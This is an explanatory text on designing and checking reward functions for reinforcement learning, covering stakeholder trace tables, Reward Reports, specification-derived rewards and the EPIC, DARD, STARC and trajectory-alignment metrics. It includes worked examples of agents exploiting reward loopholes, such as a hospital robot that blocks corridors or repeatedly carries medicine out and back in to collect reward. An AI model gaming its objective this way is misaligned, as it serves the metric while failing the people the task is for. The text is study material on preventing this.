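Patients want quiet at night, but no term in the reward function depends on noise. Because the function subtracts 0.1 for every second, the robot gets a higher reward by driving past sleeping patients at full speed.

No stakeholder asked for the robot to avoid walls. The designer probably added the penalty after seeing it scrape one. If a porter needs to push a bed through a narrow corridor, pulling over to the wall for 20 seconds earns the robot a penalty of 20 for the wall and 2 for time. Blocking the corridor for a minute until the porter gives up earns a penalty of only 6. The shaping term for progress has no outside stakeholder either, but it is harmless because it cannot change which behaviour is best. An empty stakeholder cell is therefore a reason to question the term, but it does not prove that the term is wrong.

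The nurses and the ward manager both want patients to get their medicine soon, and each has a term for it, so the reward function penalizes a late delivery twice. A 15-minute delivery loses 90 for time and another 60 for being late, which makes its return −30, so the robot does better by refusing the order. This fails the nurses' test. The manager's test would pass without the manager's term, because the nurses' term already makes the faster delivery better. Deleting the −60 penalty fixes the problem, but the designer should first ask whether the manager had another reason for the ten-minute limit.

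Both terms would be legitimate if a late delivery hurt the manager in a separate way, such as through a fine. The designer therefore needs to compare the harms behind the terms as well as the quantities they measure.

### The same faults in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues looked for similar faults in published rewards for self-driving cars. Their example of a missing term is passenger comfort, since a car rewarded only for progress may accelerate and brake harshly. Their example of redundancy is a reward function that penalises both collisions and repair costs. Both terms count damage to the car, but neither can be removed outright, because the first also covers harm to people and the second also covers wear from careless driving. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and damage to the car, then dropping the last part because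 repair costs already include it.

Of the 19 papers, 13 used reward shaping. Some of these rewarded overtaking or steering straight, and one penalised having the turn signal on. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 in detail. None of the eight described its shaping separately from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping could change the best policy, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

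Most of the eight also evaluated their trained cars by measures other than return, which makes it harder for readers to tell a bad reward function from failed training. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting both the true return and the shaped return.

Whether a reward term counts as an outcome or a hint can depend on where the car drives. In one paper, the reward function included a term for keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free. Some US states require this by law, so in those states the term traces back to a regulator. In other states, it may reflect only someone's opinion about good driving.

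Nine of the ten papers also left out details that Knox and colleagues had to request from the researchers, and some of these details seem to have been lost. One lead researcher could only suspect that the discount factor had been 0.99, and another did not know how many simulated seconds a time step lasted. Gotel and Finkelstein had found the same reliance on memory in ordinary software. Knox and colleagues suspect that papers with incomplete descriptions also have worse reward functions, but they did not test this.

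### Where do the weights come from?

Weights are the hardest part of a reward function to trace. Stakeholders may ask for safety or speed, but they rarely ask for a specific weight such as 0.1 per second. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove well enough. The accurate table entry for such a weight would be "the agent behaved acceptably with this number", which links the weight to a particular algorithm and training run, not to a stakeholder.

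In the reward function for the CARLA driving simulator, the weight on collision damage is 0.00002, and damage ranges from 0 to 1. The designers may have chosen the weight for a damage score with much larger numbers. A reviewer could check this if they had recorded the weight's source, or even just its units.

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money. The reward would be the expected change in net profit, summed over all stakeholders. Every term would then have the same unit, so designers would not have to choose weights. Projects that aim for profit, such as stock trading, already use money as a reward, but Knox and colleagues knew of no case in self-driving.

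Government agencies already use a "value of a statistical life" to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. Suppose a shortcut saves a car's passenger three minutes but raises the risk of a death by one in ten million. The added risk costs $1.16, and the three minutes are worth $1 if the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, so the car should take the longer route. Anyone who disagrees can look up where each number came from and challenge it.

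Other prices are harder to find. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison, and it also has costs for the police and the courts. A passenger may be frightened when the car brakes late, even if the car was never in danger. Designers could price such things by asking what people would pay to avoid them, but rich people can pay more, so their comfort would count for more than other people's. Pricing outcomes in money therefore makes it much clearer where the weights come from, but it doesn't settle whose valuation to use.

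### Reward Reports

A trace table covers individual terms. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a longer document for the whole system, which its designers would update for as long as people use it. It has six sections:

| Section | What the designers fill in |
|---|---|
| System details | Who deploys the system and who wrote the report; the dates when the reward function applies; a contact; further sources |
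| Optimisation intent | The goal and why it needs learning; the measures in the reward, why the designers chose them and where they came from; measures used for tuning or oversight but left out of the reward; known failures in similar systems |
| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over; the stakeholders, including those whose interests the designers leave out; how far people can understand its decisions; how they can contest them |
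| Implementation | How the designers built the reward and scaled its terms; the environment; how they measure each quantity, and when the measurement is valid; the algorithm; the data; limitations; engineering tricks that strongly affect performance |
| Evaluation | The test environment; results before deployment; how well these predict real use; the standards the system must meet, and who set them |
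| System maintenance | When the designers will next revise the report; events that would trigger an earlier revision; a log of changes and the reasons for them |

Designers have to give backward links in several of these fields, especially those on where the measures came from and how the terms were scaled. The change log would help the colleague who finds an odd weight months later. The report also has a place for stakeholders the designers deliberately left out, whom a table organised around existing terms can easily omit. But the report doesn't require a separate answer for each term, so a designer could complete it without noticing that no requirement supports the penalty for being near a wall. The two documents work best together, with the trace table in the implementation section.

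Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports for the chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing system MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and a traffic-control project called Flow. They corresponded with BlenderBot 3's designers while preparing that report, and set up a public repository where others can contribute their own. The examples show that people can apply the form to very different systems, but not that companies keep such reports up to date or that writing one leads designers to find faults.

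### Rewards derived from formal specifications

Another way to keep the links is to generate the reward from a formal statement of the task. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) uses a language called SpectRL, which has four constructions: achieve a condition, achieve it while ensuring another holds throughout, do one task and then another, or do either of two tasks. The hospital robot's task might be "achieve *has medicine*, then achieve *at ward*, ensuring *no collision*".

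Software turns this statement into a graph. Each node is a set of states, such as those in which the robot has the medicine, and each edge is a small task, such as carrying the medicine to the ward without a collision. The software creates a reward function for each edge. An engineer can trace any part of the reward to a clause in the statement, which a stakeholder can read, but somebody still has to record who asked for each clause.

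The definitions of the conditions can still contain mistakes. In one of Ambadkar and colleagues' examples, an agent must cross a nine-room building through a middle region. The region as defined includes a trap the agent cannot escape, so an agent can reach the middle correctly and then be unable to finish. Their system, AutoSpec, identifies where trained agents fail and tries several repairs, including narrowing a region or adding a stop on the way. They prove that any run that satisfies the repaired specification also satisfies the original. The repaired specification can therefore still be traced to the original, but if *has medicine* is true whenever the robot's gripper is closed, it can still accept a robot that carries nothing.

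The statement also classes each run only as a success or a failure. A 5-minute delivery and a 15-minute delivery both succeed, while a collision and a refused order both fail. Because the aim is to maximise the probability of success, a robot that delivers 60% of orders and hits somebody on the other 40% would rank above one that delivers 59% and refuses the rest. The designer can add a time limit or raise the required standard of safety, but any preference between two successes or two failures has to come from a source other than the statement.

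Ordinary reward functions trade every term off against the others, which a stakeholder may not want. In the hospital robot's reward, one collision carries the same penalty as 900,000 seconds of waiting, or about ten days. A safety officer may insist that no amount of time saved justifies a collision, and that speed should matter only when choosing between equally safe policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that, except in trivial cases, no reward function that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies this way. A very large collision penalty may still make the right policy optimal, but it will rank some of the others wrongly.

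They prove similar results for several other kinds of requirement. One is to make the worst-performing objective as good as possible, which a hospital might want so that no ward gets poor service. Another concerns what the agent is able to do, whether or not it does it, such as "always be able to return to the start". A robot that never returns satisfies this if the way back was always open, and violates it otherwise. When a requirement like these has no term in the trace table, adding one may not be enough. The designer may need a different kind of learning algorithm or a safeguard outside the reward function, and should record which in the table.

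### A fully traced reward can still have a loophole

Suppose the designer of the hospital robot deletes the wall penalty and the extra charge for lateness, and adds a penalty for noise at night. Every term can now be traced to a stakeholder or has a proof that it is harmless, and every requirement has a term and a passing test. The robot then learns to carry the medicine out of the ward and bring it back in, which takes ten seconds and earns 120 − 1 = 119. Doing this 360 times in an hour would earn 42,840, while twelve ordinary five-minute deliveries would earn 1,080.

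The pharmacist did ask for medicine to reach the ward, and the term rewards exactly that. The loophole exists because the ward door works in both directions and a run doesn't end when the medicine arrives. Neither fact is part of any one term, so a designer who checks the table row by row could easily miss the problem. To find it, the designer has to ask what the robot can do in its environment with all the terms in force.

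The table makes the loophole easier to repair once somebody has found it. The designer can see that the arrival reward came from the pharmacist, confirm that one reward per order is enough, and rerun the tests for the weights that depend on the 120.

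## What do metrics that compare two reward functions measure?

After the designer of the hospital robot limits the arrival reward to one per order, a reviewer may want to know how much the new reward function differs from the old one. Rerunning the acceptance tests shows this only for the runs in those tests. Several research groups have built metrics that compare two reward functions over a much larger set of steps, without training an agent. One of the two functions is the reference reward, the one people trust.

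### Why subtraction misleads

A simpler robot moves between a shelf, a drop-off point and a charging bay. It can wait, carry a parcel from the shelf to the drop-off, or go between the shelf and the bay in either direction. After a delivery it stays at the drop-off. The reference reward is 9 for the move from shelf to drop-off and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor is 0.9.

A colleague writes two alternatives. The first is a shaped copy of the reference, with a potential of 10 at the drop-off and 0 elsewhere, and it has the same best policy as the reference. The second adds a bonus of 3 for every step the robot waits in the bay, perhaps to keep its battery full. Under the second, a delivery has a return of 9, while going to the bay and staying there has a return of 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 27, so the best policy never delivers anything.

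The most obvious measure of how much two rewards differ, their root-mean-square difference over every pair of places, can be larger for a harmless change than for a harmful one. It is 6.4 for the harmless shaped copy and 1.0 for the harmful version with the bonus.

Scale causes a similar problem. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward function by a large constant moves it far from the original without changing which policies are better. Conversely, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for delivering are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders.

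A useful metric has to give a distance of zero to rewards that differ only in scale or potential-based shaping. Strictly speaking, this makes it a pseudometric, because a true metric gives zero only for identical rewards (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first such metric, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It has two stages. The first converts each reward function R to a canonical form, which removes any potential-based shaping:

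C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are the step's state, action and next state, and E is an average over random states S and S′ and a random action A, all drawn independently. The formula takes the reward for the step, adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts the average reward for leaving s. The last term is the same for every step and only centres the rewards.

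Subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels the shaping that comes from the potential of s. Raising that potential by 1 lowers both the reward for every step out of s and the average by 1, so the difference between them stays the same. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way.

The second stage compares the two canonical rewards on a sample of steps, using the Pearson correlation ρ. This is 1 if the two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship and −1 if they lie on a falling line. The Pearson distance is

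D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward function has no effect on the distance.

These are the values for the three-place robot when EPIC gives every pair of places equal weight:

| Step | Reference | Shaped copy | With bonus | Canonical form of reference and shaped copy | Canonical form with bonus |
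|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf to shelf | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Shelf to drop-off | 9 | 18 | 9 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Shelf to bay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.9 | −3.3 |
| Drop-off to shelf | 0 | −10 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Drop-off to drop-off | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| Drop-off to bay | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Bay to shelf | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Bay to drop-off | 0 | 9 | 0 | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Bay to bay | 0 | 0 | 3 | −0.9 | 1.7 |

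The shaped copy has the same canonical form as the reference, so its distance is 0. The version with the bonus has a correlation of 0.889 with the reference and a distance of 0.24.

### The score depends on the coverage

The person running the comparison has to choose the distribution to sample steps from, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. This choice can change the distance between the same two reward functions. If the sample for the three-place robot includes only the shelf and the drop-off, the bonus never appears and the distance is 0. The distance is 0.24 if all three places are equally common, and 0.63 if 80% of the sampled places are the charging bay.

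A designer who sampled recordings of a well-behaved robot would probably get something close to the first result, because such a robot has little reason to visit the bay.

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this problem in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They compared several reward functions with the true one, using steps from a random agent, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two. They then trained agents on each reward function and measured their return under the true reward, where higher is better. Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.19.

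| Reward function | EPIC, random steps | EPIC, expert steps | EPIC, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
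| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

EPIC ranks the four learned rewards in the same order on every sample, and that order matches the returns. The researchers wrote the fifth reward, Mirage, to defeat the metric. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The random agent rarely goes there and the expert almost never does, so EPIC ranks Mirage best of the five on either sample alone. EPIC reveals the flaw only when it uses the mixture of the two samples.

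Gleave and colleagues recommend a sample that covers all plausible steps. This is sensible, but designers may leave out behaviour they haven't thought of, as they may when writing acceptance tests.

### How much does a small EPIC distance guarantee?

The regret of a policy is the return it loses, under the reference reward, compared with the best policy. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that is optimal for the other reward function has a regret of at most

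16K‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the reference reward. K depends on how well the sample covers the steps that the two optimal policies take. K is large if the policies take a step much more often than it appears in the sample, and the bound does not apply if the sample leaves that step out entirely, so the distance of 0 on the sample without the charging bay provides no guarantee.

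The bound shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, even if the agent later works in an environment with different dynamics. At ordinary distances, though, it is too loose to be much use. For the three-place robot with equal weights, the distance is 0.24 and the bound allows a regret of more than 1,000, although the most the robot can lose is 9. The bound falls below 9 only when the distance is about 0.002 or less. The robot does lose all 9, so a designer can't treat 0.24 as a small error just because the scale goes up to 1.

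EPIC recognises equivalent rewards better than a simpler metric, the Pearson distance between the returns of whole runs. Gleave and colleagues compared hand-written sparse rewards with equivalent shaped versions in a task where an agent moves along a line towards the centre. EPIC gave distances below 0.001, while the simpler metric gave 0.56 for one pair. The runs began in different places, so shaping shifted their returns by different amounts.

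EPIC can also find differences that training would not reveal. In a small grid world, two reward functions called Path and Cliff have the same best policy as long as the agent always moves where it intends to. If it sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour to avoid falling. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27, but someone who trained agents only in the grid without slipping could conclude that they were equivalent.

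A quick version of the calculation made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training agents on the same reward functions would have taken over four hours.

### DARD

EPIC's canonical form includes steps that cannot happen, so the table for the three-place robot has a row for jumping from the bay straight to the drop-off. Gleave and colleagues included these steps deliberately because they might become possible in another environment. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that a learned reward function may give arbitrary values for steps unlike any in its training data, such as a home robot teleporting across a room.

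Hand-written rewards can have this problem too. Suppose a driving reward penalises the square of the car's speed, calculated from its change in position. EPIC may pair two positions 1 km apart, and if a time step lasts a tenth of a second, the car appears to travel at 10,000 metres per second. A few penalties this large could outweigh all the realistic steps in the comparison.

Wulfe and colleagues' metric, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), replaces EPIC's random states with states the agent could reach:

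C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that the agent could reach from s in one step, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. DARD needs a simulator or a learned model of the environment to find these states. Potential-based shaping still does not affect the result, and the second stage uses the same Pearson distance. The last term pairs a neighbour of s with a neighbour of s′. The agent may not be able to get from one to the other in a single step, but such steps are much closer to realistic ones than EPIC's are.

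Wulfe and colleagues tested two metrics, EPIC and DARD, in a task where an agent steers between bouncing balls and in Reacher, where a simulated arm reaches for a target. They also wrote a reward function that equals a shaped copy of the reference on possible steps and is random noise on impossible ones. In the bouncing balls task, DARD gave a distance of 0 between this function and the reference, but EPIC gave 0.64, even though agents trained on the function did at least as well as agents trained on the reference.

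In Reacher, they compared two learned rewards, using steps from an agent that moved at random:

| Learned reward | DARD | EPIC | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| From reward labels | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| From preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

EPIC gives the worse of the two reward functions the smaller distance from the reference. DARD ranks them correctly, but its two distances are similar despite a large difference in returns.

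In another experiment, closer to ordinary reward design, Wulfe and colleagues made 128 reward functions by randomly weighting the three terms of the Reacher reward, which cover distance from the target, large movements and reaching the target. Reward functions with a lower DARD distance from the reference generally trained better agents. The sign of the weight on reaching the target mattered most, because when it was negative the arm learned to stay away from the target. Some reward functions close to the reference still trained poor agents, because they were nearly sparse and the algorithm needed more time to learn from them.

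DARD works badly when neighbouring steps have nearly the same reward, because noise then dominates the small differences it compares. This happens when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly. In PointMaze, DARD gave a well-fitted learned reward a distance of 0.195, compared with EPIC's 0.015. With time steps five times as long, DARD's distance fell to 0.016. This limitation is likely to matter in practice because many robots run with short time steps and rewards based on distance.

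### STARC

Skalse and colleagues, who include Adam Gleave, the lead author of the EPIC paper, propose a family of metrics called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). A STARC metric has three stages:

1. **Canonicalise.** Remove potential-based shaping, and also any change that redistributes reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If an action succeeds half the time, for example, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure becomes equivalent to 5 either way.
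2. **Normalise.** Divide by the size of the result, so that scale does not matter.
3. **Measure.** Take the distance between the two normalised rewards.

The easiest way to do the first stage is to choose any fixed policy π and calculate

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V(s) is the expected return of following π from state s, and the average is over the states S′ that the action might lead to. The result shows how much better or worse it is to take the action once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

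For the three-place robot, let π be the policy of waiting in place forever. Under the reference, carrying the parcel to the drop-off is worth 9 more than waiting, and every other move is worth 0. The shaped copy gives the same numbers. With the bonus, the delivery is still worth 9, but moving from the shelf to the bay is worth 27, more than the delivery itself, and moving from the bay to the shelf is worth −30. After normalisation, the straight-line distance between the reference and the reward with the bonus is 1.25, where 0 means equivalent and 2 means opposite. Halved to match EPIC's scale, it is 0.63, compared with EPIC's 0.24. A different choice of π would give a different distance.

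A STARC distance is zero exactly when both reward functions put all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove two bounds. Let J₁ be the expected return under the reference. If the other reward function ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d,

where d is the STARC distance, max J₁ and min J₁ are the best and worst expected returns any policy can get, and U is a constant for the environment. The lower bound has the same form with a smaller constant L. It guarantees that some pair of policies exists for which the loss is at least that large. A small distance therefore means that the possible loss is small, and a large distance means that some change the other reward function approves of would be costly. Any metric with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. The proofs assume finite numbers of states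 and actions.

"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" criticizes EPIC mainly because its bound compares the loss with the size of the reward numbers, not with the range of returns the agent could get. If a reward function contains large numbers but the returns of the best and worst policies differ by only 1, a loss of 0.9 is nearly the largest possible, yet it may still count as minor under EPIC's bound. The paper also proves that EPIC can give a positive distance to two reward functions that rank all policies identically. It criticizes DARD because it has no proven bound on regret and because impossible steps can still influence it.

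EPIC's weaker guarantees can be defended on the grounds that it was designed to work without knowing the environment's dynamics. Gleave and colleagues note that no metric can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment, because where actions have no effect, all policies do equally well and even opposite rewards cause no regret. STARC's guarantees are stronger because they are specific to one environment, so a designer who changes the map should recalculate the distance.

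In their main experiment, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They measured how well each metric correlated with the regret of optimal policies:

| Metric | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, with the same type of distance as EPIC | 0.856 |
| STARC, using sums of absolute differences | 0.873 |

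STARC is better, though not by a huge margin, and random rewards may not resemble the mistakes people make.

Skalse and colleagues also tried STARC on hand-written rewards in Reacher, where they had to estimate the distances from samples. The estimated distance from the reference reward was 0.90 for a version with random shaping, 1.26 for a version with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the reference with its sign reversed. The order is right, but the true distance for the shaped version is 0. They attribute the excess to sampling noise, which can only add to the estimate. A designer who rejected every reward function above some fixed distance could therefore reject a good one.

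### A yes-or-no test

A designer who measures the distance between two reward functions must still decide how much difference is too much. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) replace the distance with a pass-or-fail test, which they compare to a driving test. A few well-chosen questions determine whether a robot's optimal behaviour would also be optimal for the human.

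The method assumes that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. Take the robot with the charging bay again, and let d be the reward for a delivery and b the reward for each step of waiting in the bay. Under the reference, the best policy always heads for the drop-off. For each state, the method compares the best action with each worse one and works out what the weights must satisfy to prefer the best:

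- At the shelf, delivering now must beat waiting one step first: d > 0.9d, so d > 0.
- In the bay, leaving now must beat waiting one step first: 0.9d > 0.81d + b, so b < 0.09d.

The other comparisons add nothing new. With d = 9, the bonus must be below 0.81, so a bonus of 3 fails and one of 0.5 passes. EPIC or STARC would give a positive distance for both bonuses, without showing that only the bonus of 3 changes the best behaviour.

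In matrix form, the test is Δw′ > 0, where w′ holds the weights being tested and each row of Δ is the difference in expected feature totals between a best action and a worse one. Brown and colleagues prove that if every entry of Δw′ is positive, every policy optimal for w′ is also optimal for the reference. Passing is sufficient but not necessary for this, so a reward function that fails may still be acceptable. Linear programming removes redundant rows to shorten the test.

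A tester who can't read the weights can use comparisons of trajectories instead. In one grid world, the reference reward is 50 for reaching a goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for each square of water. The tester only needs to ask whether the robot would rather reach the goal than visit more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares than water. These two questions are acceptance tests like those for the boat race, but the method derives them from the reference and proves that they are sufficient.

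The proof depends on strong assumptions. The robot must act optimally for its reward function, which a partly trained agent does not. The two reward functions must use the same features, so the method can't be used to test a new version that measures something the reference doesn't. The tester must also know the environment well enough to work out the best policy under the reference.

Brown and colleagues also built approximate tests from preferences in a driving simulator. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one needed only six questions, selected from 100 preferences. In a small pilot with real human preferences, accuracy was 72%. The drop suggests the hard part is finding out what the human wants, which the exact version of the method assumes is already known.

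### Where does the reference come from?

All four methods compare a reward function with one that somebody already trusts. Designers rarely have a trusted reward function, and if they did, they could usually train the agent on it instead. Muslimani and colleagues make this objection to EPIC and DARD, and Gleave and colleagues themselves accept that comparison with a true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. According to *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022), researchers have typically used EPIC to benchmark algorithms and evaluate learned rewards, where they know the true reward because they chose it.

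A wrong reference also makes these metrics misleadingly reassuring. If the hospital robot's reference has no term for noise at night, a new version with the same omission can have a distance of 0, while a version that adds the term will have a positive distance. The metrics measure agreement with the reference, so stakeholders still have to validate it by other means.

Even so, there are at least three situations in which a designer has something worth comparing against.

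Stakeholders can often agree on a sparse reward, such as 9 for a delivery, that is too hard to learn from. Muslimani and colleagues allow for this exception. If the designer adds shaping to make the reward dense, a distance of 0 between the dense and sparse rewards on a broad sample is good evidence that the shaping is potential-based, however complicated the code. A positive distance means something else has changed, and the designer can look for the steps where the canonical rewards differ most. In the table for the three-place robot, the largest gap is for waiting in the bay, where the colleague added the bonus.

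The choice of sample matters here too. In the bouncing-balls task, Wulfe and colleagues often found only zeros in small samples of random behaviour, which leaves the correlation undefined. They used an expert's steps for that analysis instead, but those would tend to miss loopholes, so a mixture like the one that exposed Mirage is safer.

A metric can also compare a new version of a reward function with the approved one. Wulfe and colleagues suggest this for learned rewards that engineers regularly retrain, and it suits hand-written rewards equally well. The engineer measures the distance between the two versions on the old version's validation data. If the distance is small, the release can go ahead. If it is large, somebody inspects the steps where the two disagree. A change that should have no effect, such as tidying up the code, should give a distance of 0. A deliberate repair should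 give a nonzero distance, and the versions should differ only on the steps the repair was meant to affect.

Each new version should be compared with the version stakeholders approved, not just with its predecessor. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so after ten revisions of 0.05 each, the reward could end up as far as 0.5 from the approved version. Rare events should also be sampled deliberately. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD may treat two driving rewards that differ only in how they penalise a crash as equivalent if neither the data nor the model of the environment includes collisions. The comparison also assumes a single discount factor. Changing only the discount factor therefore gives a distance of 0, even if the best policy changes, as it did for the warehouse robot.

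When no true reward exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by distance, on the theory that a large group is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at it. A team could do the same with reward functions that different engineers wrote separately. If the drafts disagree, at least one must be wrong or the requirement must be unclear. Agreement is weaker evidence, because people often make the same mistakes, as they did in the Hungry-Thirsty study.

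Where none of these is available, Muslimani and colleagues replace the reference reward with a stakeholder's own ranking of trajectories.

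## How well does a reward agree with a stakeholder's rankings?

People who can't write a reward function can usually say which of two trajectories they prefer. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (Muslimani et al.) is based on these judgements. It compares a person's ranking of trajectories with their ranking by return under the reward function, and ranges from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Like an acceptance test, it requires no training, but unlike one, it measures how close a failing reward function came to passing.

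### Counting the pairs

The score is Kendall's τ-b, a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order.
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders.
- X₀ is the number of pairs with equal returns where the person prefers one run.
- Y₀ is the number of pairs with different returns where the person has no preference.

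The formula leaves out pairs that the reward and the stakeholder both rank as ties. It counts only the pairs the stakeholder compared, so they don't have to compare every possible pair.

In the driving example, a safe drive, a parked car, a crash and a policy that crashes one time in ten form six pairs. The reward function reverses one of them, because it ranks the risky policy above the parked car, so the score is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 0.67. Changing the returns changes the score:

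| Safe drive | Parked | Crash | Risky policy | Reversed pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −50 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10 | −50 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | −500 | −41 | 0 | 1.00 |

All three reward functions are valid under the optimal-policy definition, but the score tells them apart.

When there are no ties, a score of s means that the two rankings agree on (1 + s)/2 of the pairs, or 83% for a score of 0.67. Ties make scores harder to interpret. If the person has a preference in every pair and the reward function reverses none of them, the formula reduces to √(P / (P + X₀)). A function that gets half of the pairs right and ties the other half then scores 0.71, while a function without ties would have to get about 85% right for the same score. Sparse rewards benefit most from this because they give many different failures the same return. The four counts are therefore worth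 reporting next to the score.

### When shaping leaves the score unchanged

A useful score should not change when a designer adds potential-based shaping. Shaping lowers each return by the potential of the starting state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that the score is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if both sides of each comparison have the same distribution of starting states.

Shaping can reverse the ranking of two trajectories that start in different states. In the warehouse robot example, the potential was minus the number of moves left. A delivery from four moves away has a return of 4.58, and a robot that stays parked ten moves away has a return of 0. Shaping subtracts the starting potential, which is −4 for the delivery and −10 for the parked robot, so the returns become 8.58 and 10. The parked robot now ranks higher, and the designer might look for an error that doesn't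 exist.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes the score. Adding a constant to every step doesn't change it either if runs never end, but in tasks that end, adding a positive constant favours longer runs, such as those where a spacecraft hovers instead of landing.

### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners studied an expert's ranking of 12 runs in the Hungry-Thirsty grid world, with videos, and then repeatedly chose which of two reward functions suited the expert better. They saw only the reward functions in one condition, the scores as well in another, and the scores and a chart comparing the two rankings in the third.

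| | Reward functions only | With scores | With scores and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better function | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Reported workload (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |

A reward function counted as better if its trained agents spent more time fed, averaged over three learning algorithms and many settings. Without the scores, 55% of participants did no better than chance, though three made no mistakes. Participants also worked faster on average with the scores, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times exclude the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

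The researchers in this study generated the ranking from the task metric, the number of steps without hunger, rather than asking an expert. They used the same metric to decide which answers were right. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use the score when the ranking is perfect, but not how well the score works with rankings by people.

The reward functions in most pairs also performed quite differently. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the worse one kept agents fed for fewer than two steps of a 200-step run, while the better one kept them fed for between 30 and 52. Designers often have to choose between functions whose performance is much closer.

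Most participants liked the chart, and two liked the score on its own least because it gave too little detail. A list of the misordered pairs would also help by showing the designer which behaviour to look at.

### Tuning eight weights for a lunar lander

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* describes a harder test, in which 11 practitioners had to set the reward weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Its reward function has eight terms, covering progress towards the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, the use of two kinds of engine, crashing and landing safely.

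An expert had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change to the weights, all participants saw the returns of both runs in each pair. Six of them also saw the score, which summarized how well the returns matched the expert's choices, but received no other help.

The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights and recorded how often they landed on the pad:

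| Group | Score | Landed on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Without the score | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Without the score | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Without the score | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Without the score | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| With the score | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| With the score | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| With the score | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| With the score | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
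| With the score | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| With the score | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

Agents landed on the pad in an average of 63% of runs when participants saw the score and 20% when they did not. The difference is barely statistically significant. One participant accounts for the whole 20%, and with a second success in that group the difference would not have been significant. Participants who saw the score adjusted the weights only slightly less often, an average of 44 times compared with 50 for the others.

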